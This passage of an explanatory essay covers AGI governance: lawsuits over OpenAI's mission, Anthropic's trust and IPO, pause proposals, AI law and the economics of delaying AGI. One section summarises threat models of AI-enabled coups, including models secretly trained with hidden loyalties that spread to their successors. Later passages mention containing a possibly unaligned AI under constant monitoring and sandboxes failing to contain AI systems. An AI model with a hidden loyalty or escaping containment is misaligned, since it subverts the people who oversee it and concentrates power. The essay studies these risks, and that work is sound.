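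Elon Musk, who helped to found and fund OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued in 2024 to enforce the mission. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He asked for up to $150 billion, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had missed the time limits, which were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the case, so no court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that an antitrust question remained open.

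Bonta went back to court in November 2026, this time over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI answered that he had singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. His claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), which apply to any business. He therefore doesn't have to prove what benefits humanity, which makes ordinary law easier to enforce than a mission. But he sued four months after the attack, and suing afterward would be little use if an AGI caused irreversible harm.

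### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with the stated purpose "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* explains that shareholders can sue if they think the directors are balancing profit and purpose badly, but the people the purpose is meant to benefit can't. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough to bring such a case. That is about a millionth of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, which was $1.75 trillion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Winning would be much harder, because Delaware law protects informed, disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgment would have approved their decision.

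Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic wants the trust's five trustees to have no financial stake in the company. Before the listing, the trust could elect four of the seven directors, though one of those seats was vacant. The trust's governing agreement is not public (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

Anthropic changed the arrangement when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. NPR still counts four directors for the trust, but according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust chooses only three outright. Other shareholders elect three more, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

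The founders decide by majority vote among themselves how to cast their 50.1% as a block, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Four founders can therefore decide who fills three seats. If the trust disagreed with the founders, it could be sure of only three of the seven votes.

The trust could also be dissolved. NPR reports that this requires the unanimous agreement of the seven founders and the support of a majority of voting shareholders. If the founders' own 50.1% counts towards that majority, they need no other shareholders' support. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned that founders and employees could combine to "neutralize" the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. The Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but under the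 prospectus it can influence them only through the choice of directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes.

There is no public record of the trust opposing Anthropic's founders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between them helped Anthropic delay Claude Mythos, but "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and negotiations broke down in February 2026. The refusal is better evidence than the delay that Anthropic's leaders will give up business on principle. It also left a private company and an elected government disagreeing about what the public interest required.

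Each founder's stake is now worth more than $20 billion, although all seven have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, complains that the founders' voting power leaves shareholders unable to hold the company to account. Giving shareholders more power would not obviously help the public, since many of them invested to make money and lose some when a model is delayed. The trust was a reasonable attempt to give the deciding vote to someone other than the founders or shareholders, but the listing weakened it.

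### How a small group could take power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check on their power, because a leader with AI systems that follow orders would need far fewer willing soldiers and officials.

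They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, and that loyalty could spread as the model helps build its successors or enters military systems. Or a few people could have sole use of abilities such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy, with millions of copies of an AI system working for them at once.

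A secret loyalty is as hard to detect as scheming, but a model with one would be doing what someone trained it to do, so better alignment techniques could make the loyalty more reliable.

There are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is close. Software can't occupy a capital, so a plotter would need either drones or robots, which armies are slow to buy, or enough soldiers who still follow orders. If several companies and countries have AI of similar strength, the others can help detect and resist an attempt by one of them. Secret plots also tend to leak when many engineers can inspect the training. These reasons would be weaker if AI research sped up so much that a lead of a few months became decisive, or if AI had already replaced most of the engineers who might leak a plot.

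Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect the models for secret loyalties, and share powerful abilities among several institutions that can check one another. The last proposal conflicts with the common safety measure of restricting access. Limiting Astra's full hacking ability to a few testers keeps it away from criminals but also concentrates it. Giving courts, legislatures and rival agencies access would reduce that concentration without releasing the ability to everyone, though each new user would increase the risk of a leak.

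### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route, by which people could lose influence even if no AI disobeyed anyone. They argue that economies, governments and culture serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, each firm or ministry has reason to replace people, who then lose the leverage their work gave them.

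The losses could reinforce one another. A company that employed few people could use its profits to lobby for rules that suit it. A government that collected most of its revenue from such companies would have less reason to listen to voters, who would then find those rules harder to change.

The danger is more political than material. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI triples output to 300 but cuts the workers' share to 5%, or 15 units, leaving owners with 285. A 16% tax on the owners' income would replace the 45 units that workers lost, and owners would still have about six times as much as before. There would be plenty to share, but people without economic leverage would have to persuade those who had it to keep paying the tax.

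Critics of this account can point out that people would still own property and vote, and could ask their own AI systems to warn them of what was happening and argue for them. Critics can also cite Norway, which became rich from oil, an industry that needs few workers, and stayed a democracy. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and some other oil states have used the revenue to buy off or suppress their citizens. Competition could also keep people from acting on good advice. A firm whose AI correctly warned it about disempowerment could still go bankrupt if it kept expensive staff while its rivals did not.

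Kulveit and colleagues have found a plausible mechanism, but its speed depends on how quickly automation advances, which experts dispute. So far, AI has had little measurable effect on total employment. People also disagree about whether the outcome would be bad. David Dalrymple thinks a gradual loss of human power is inevitable and could turn out well.

### Which human interests?

Even an owner who wanted to serve humanity would have to decide what that meant. Jill Fisch, who teaches business law at the University of Pennsylvania, told HeadTopics that the meaning of socially responsible AI is "just really contestable".

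Voting doesn't always settle such questions. Suppose three people must choose how an AGI answers questions about assisted dying. It could give full information (F), give limited information and refer the person to a doctor (L), or refuse (R). The first person ranks the options F, L, R. The second ranks them L, R, F. The third prefers a refusal but dislikes half-measures, so ranks them R, F, L. Two of the three prefer F to L, two prefer L to R, and two prefer R to F. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer a different one.

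The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a general problem. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent order while meeting a few mild conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result. Democracies still make decisions, because citizens accept a procedure even when they dislike its result. The philosopher Iason Gabriel similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the aim should be to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to discover the one true morality.

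OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave. The table compares the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* with *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions count | OpenAI's fixed rules first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's | Anthropic, the business and the user, with generally decreasing trust |
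| Main method | A chain of command with many worked examples | Good judgment, with a few absolute limits |
| Limits on power | No help with mass surveillance or with eroding participation in civic life | No help with illegitimate seizures of extreme power, even for Anthropic |
| Contested moral and political questions | Objective by default | Balanced, usually without volunteering its own opinion |
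| Who can change the document | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Both companies want their models to obey customers within rules that customers can't remove. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help with seizures of power, as a soldier might, which directly addresses the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. The insurer in the opening example is a harder case because its letters are truthful and legal, and the patients aren't the ones instructing the model. A model that followed either company's document might raise a concern, but neither document clearly forbids the letters.

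Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, would rely more on explicit rules than Anthropic does. Rules are more predictable and easier for outsiders to debate, while judgment works better in cases that nobody foresaw. A more basic criticism is that a private company writes each document and can rewrite it. Anthropic also exempts some specialised models from its constitution, and a promise not to help seize power matters most for models that governments and armies use. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" might not even ask the right questions about public benefit.

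Some AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting principles had only about a half overlap with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles but did not commit to following them in its products. OpenAI later surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its *Model Spec* in response. Both exercises show that public input is practical, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

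### How earlier technologies spread

The optimistic view is that nobody needs to settle humanity's interests in advance. Electricity, vaccines and mobile phones came from inventors and firms with narrow aims, and billions of people now benefit from them. Competition pushed down prices, courts punished some abuses, and voters demanded safety rules and public services. The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

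AI has followed this pattern so far. Several companies compete to sell similar models, anyone can use a capable chatbot for free, and developers give away other models for people to run themselves. If that continues, the insurer's patients could each have their own AGI to fill in the extra form.

The benefits of earlier technologies did not always reach workers quickly. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later, when factories still needed workers and Parliament was extending the vote to more of them. An AGI could end the need for workers, and elections would then have to do more to spread the benefits than they did in Victorian Britain.

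## Could a guarantee be made a condition of building AGI?

Governments already require companies to show that a drug or nuclear reactor is safe enough before they sell the drug or start the reactor. No law in the United States or the European Union applies that rule to AGI, and the closest proposals concern superintelligence. If only one developer waited, another could build AGI first, and there is also a serious argument that waiting would cause deaths.

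### What the proposals would require

The strictest well-known proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be built "safely and controllably" and strong public support for building it. More than 70,000 people have signed it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo.

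Scientists could reach a consensus without a proof, so a very good safety case might be enough. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether there is a consensus or how many scientists could dissent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a treaty with a similar demand, which would prevent superintelligence until someone could develop it safely.

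By July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asks for much less. It asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the reasoning: no company or country can slow things down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says the signatories want the tools ready for later and did not call for a slowdown now.

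On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Under his plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether it follows its own safety practices. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek coordination with China while still restricting its access to advanced chips.

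On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Companies could not use a powerful new model to help develop its successor for 60 to 90 days. The law might also forbid them to train or deploy models at a given level of ability without safeguards suited to that level. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but would let a regulator set the levels (UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*).

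That last rule would be a real condition on development, though it could require far less than a guarantee. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that careful companies can make the risks very small. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that he asserts this without arguing for it.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with the limits rising as safeguards improve. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that developers would need safeguards in place before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News notes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, and that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would play or what would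 happen to a company that broke the rules.

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario describing what AI Futures Project thinks should happen. The United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Executive summary*, countries would first declare their computing facilities, pause all new training and negotiate, then resume under joint rules. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that development would pause again in the mid-2030s, with AI at about the level of the most brilliant people. The safety case at that stage would rest mainly on secure data centres and constant monitoring, because the AI might not be fully aligned. People would use this AI to solve alignment before going further.

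Even with this slowdown, change would be fast by ordinary standards. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause as a first step towards such an agreement.

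| Proposal | What it would hold back | What would let work continue | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not stated |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | No condition | Not stated |
| Amodei | Dangerous or fast-improving frontier models | Tests, a waiting period and matching safeguards | A regulator, with independent testers |
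| OpenAI | Superintelligence above a rising limit | Safeguards for each level | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project | AI beyond the best human level, until about 2040 | Secure containment first, then a solution to alignment | The United States and China |

The statement and the AI Futures plan would require something close to a guarantee, but only before anyone builds superintelligence. Either could allow an AGI that nobody had shown to be aligned, and the AI Futures plan depends on having one.

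### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs in this category. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and it can order a model off the market. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they train or release a model.

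A voluntary code that accompanies the act goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each company sets its own standard. The act itself requires an assessment before sale for AI in certain high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. Those duties concern particular uses rather than general intelligence, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

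California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, about what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in five minutes. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safeguards in place before they started training a model, including a way to shut it down.

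New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's disclosure rules. The amended act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois laws on AI in hiring and therapy restrict those uses but do not cover the training of general-purpose models.

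The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court.

None of these measures requires a developer to prove to an outside judge that a general-purpose model is safe before training or releasing it. China does require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but the assessment mostly covers forbidden content. The US government has still held back models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar abilities in it. Officials can therefore stop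 a release, but they acted because of what the models could do, and the controls restricted access to finished models without stopping anyone from training new ones.

Amodei's first step has made the most progress. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. Federal legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already have a bill to ban superintelligence. Trump opposes a slowdown, so any such law would probably need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

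### Why developers don't wait alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back until a model is shown to be safe. The table scores the four outcomes, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers most prefer that both hold back, because this protects them from a disaster and neither falls behind. But if A holds back alone, it loses its customers and its lead while B creates the danger anyway. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should hold back only if *p* is above one half. Two developers who both want to slow down may therefore race because neither trusts the other enough.

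Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the industry to a harsher game, the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison would be exact if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would gain enormous profit or power. Each developer would then do better by racing whatever the other did, so only a penalty, not trust, could deter them. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and impose a penalty *F*, cheating stops being worthwhile when *d* × *F* is greater than 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of the cheats, but if they catch only one in ten, the penalty must exceed 10.

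The laboratories' public statements fit the milder game. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Their actions since then are less clear. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

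Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law, since a joint limit on new products can look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. A statute would remove that doubt and impose the same delay on every American developer, but it would not bind developers abroad.

### Checking computing power

Inspectors could enforce a limit on AI training more easily than a limit on most software, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Only a few companies design these chips, and few factories can make them. Under the AI Futures plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each other's auditors could inspect. The group estimates that this would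 account for 98.5% of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring equipment would take another one to two years to develop.

The missing 1.5% of chips could do only slow training. A run that would take all of a country's chips a month would take a hidden 1.5% of them about five and a half years. The group thinks a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But if better methods made training ten times as efficient, the same run would take less than seven months, so the protection weakens as methods improve over time.

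Monitoring of this kind would give each side a reason to expect the other to hold back, and would make cheating easier to catch. But it shows only how much computing a developer does, not whether the resulting system is safe. To judge safety, the AI Futures plan relies on what *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as near-total openness. Each country would see the other's AI research, and the two would negotiate over anything that either disliked. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no procedure for making these decisions. Two rival governments would often disagree. If work had to stop whenever they did, either country could impose a ban, but if work could continue, the guarantee would not really be a condition of building AGI.

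The United States and China are far from any such agreement. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Reuters. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

Trump and Xi had both rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that Xi dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China has an obvious reason to object, since Amodei would slow AI development while keeping the chip restrictions that hold China back. The AI Futures Project expects China to accept a more equal deal because an enforced tie would be better for China than its current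 second place. That is plausible, but such a deal would require the United States to give up its lead.

### The case against waiting

A rule that bound only American companies could hand the lead to less careful ones. Amodei says that the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A law that made them wait a year for evidence of safety could erase that lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that even the treaty it proposes would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry. But racing may not preserve the lead either. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model.

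The people who enforced the condition would also have great power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government that decided who may build AGI could favour its friends or keep the only unrestricted system for itself, creating the danger of concentrated power that Davidson and colleagues describe. Large companies might also shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Amodei wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he doesn't say where the cutoff falls. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that Anthropic could write the rules to suit itself, because industries usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while AI regulation is being debated openly before a wary public.

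A more basic objection is that developers might never meet the condition. Nobody can yet define "serves human interests" precisely enough to prove that a system does so, and a few determined sceptics could prevent a scientific consensus indefinitely. A ban that lasts until someone provides a guarantee would then be permanent. Some supporters would accept that because they think nobody should build AGI unless it can be shown to be safe.

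Even they would have trouble keeping the ban in force. *Introducing Plan A* argues that a deal should achieve its purpose within a couple of decades, because arms-control treaties tend to lapse. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and training methods also keep improving. If researchers could one day train a dangerous AI on a university's computers, inspectors could no longer find everyone who was trying. During a very long wait, people who ignored the ban could therefore build AGI.

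### What a year's delay would cost

Waiting also postpones whatever good an AGI would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the people alive.

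Suppose an AGI would prevent all those deaths but has a probability *P* of killing everyone when its makers launch it. If they launch it now, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − *P*. If they wait a year, 0.8% of people die first, but safety research lowers the risk by some amount *D*. Waiting saves more lives if:

(1 − 0.008) × (1 − *P* + *D*) > 1 − *P*

When *P* is small, this means *D* must be more than about 0.8 percentage points for waiting to be worthwhile. If the risk is 10% and a year of research would remove a tenth of it, the risk falls by 1 point, which is enough to justify the wait. If the risk is 5%, removing a tenth of it lowers the risk by only half a point, and waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents.

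Other assumptions change the break-even point a great deal.

| What AGI would do | Whose lives count | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent all deaths | People alive now | 0.8 points |
| Prevent a quarter of deaths | People alive now | 0.2 points |
| Postpone each death by 10 years | People alive now | 0.2 points |
| Prevent all deaths | Also everyone born in the next 1,000 years | Less than 0.05 points |

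The third row assumes that the average person would lose 40 years of life to extinction, four times the loss from each death that AGI would have postponed. The last row assumes 130 million births a year, so extinction would end 8 billion present lives and prevent about 130 billion future ones. A year's delay would still result in 62 million deaths. Someone who counts more distant generations would accept an even longer delay for a tiny gain in safety.

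Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier warnings about superintelligence, considers only people alive now. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then gives them more expected years of life than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that everyone dies. This is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

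The 97% figure depends on valuing a 3% chance of living 1,400 years slightly more than living 40 years for certain, a gamble few people would take. It also leaves out the option of launching later. When Bostrom adds that option, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He finds that either very fast or very slow safety research favours an early launch.

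The simple calculation above shows why. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting gains too little, so it is best to launch at once. If it removes 10% a year, the best delay is ten years. If it halves the risk every year, the best delay is four years.

These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom assumes a constant rate, which is 2.5% a year for a life expectancy of 40 years. At that rate, the ten-year delay in the example falls to zero. The real rate among people alive today would start near 0.8% and rise as they aged, so his assumption overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting.

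Bostrom often favours moving quickly to an AGI and then pausing briefly before its full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. The pause would be useful, but the developer would have to keep the AGI contained throughout, and OpenAI's sandboxes failed to contain much weaker systems in 2026.

Critics in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that the calculation sets aside nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow viewpoint all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

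The decision-makers may also have different interests from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish decision-makers should accept more. A 75-year-old has roughly a 3% chance of dying within a year, so a leader of that age who cared only about personal survival would accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk by about 3 percentage points. That is nearly four times the reduction the average person would need.

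Economic growth is a weaker reason to hurry than cures are. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year people use it. Using it is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption. Jones starts with a value of 6 times, which rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

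In Jones's model, how long people should keep using a risky AI depends on how quickly extra income adds less to their well-being. If each doubling of income improves life by the same amount, they should stop after 40 years. By then, incomes are 55 times as high and people have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra income shrinks somewhat faster (a coefficient of 2 instead of 1 in the usual formula), they should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if the AI lowers death rates too.
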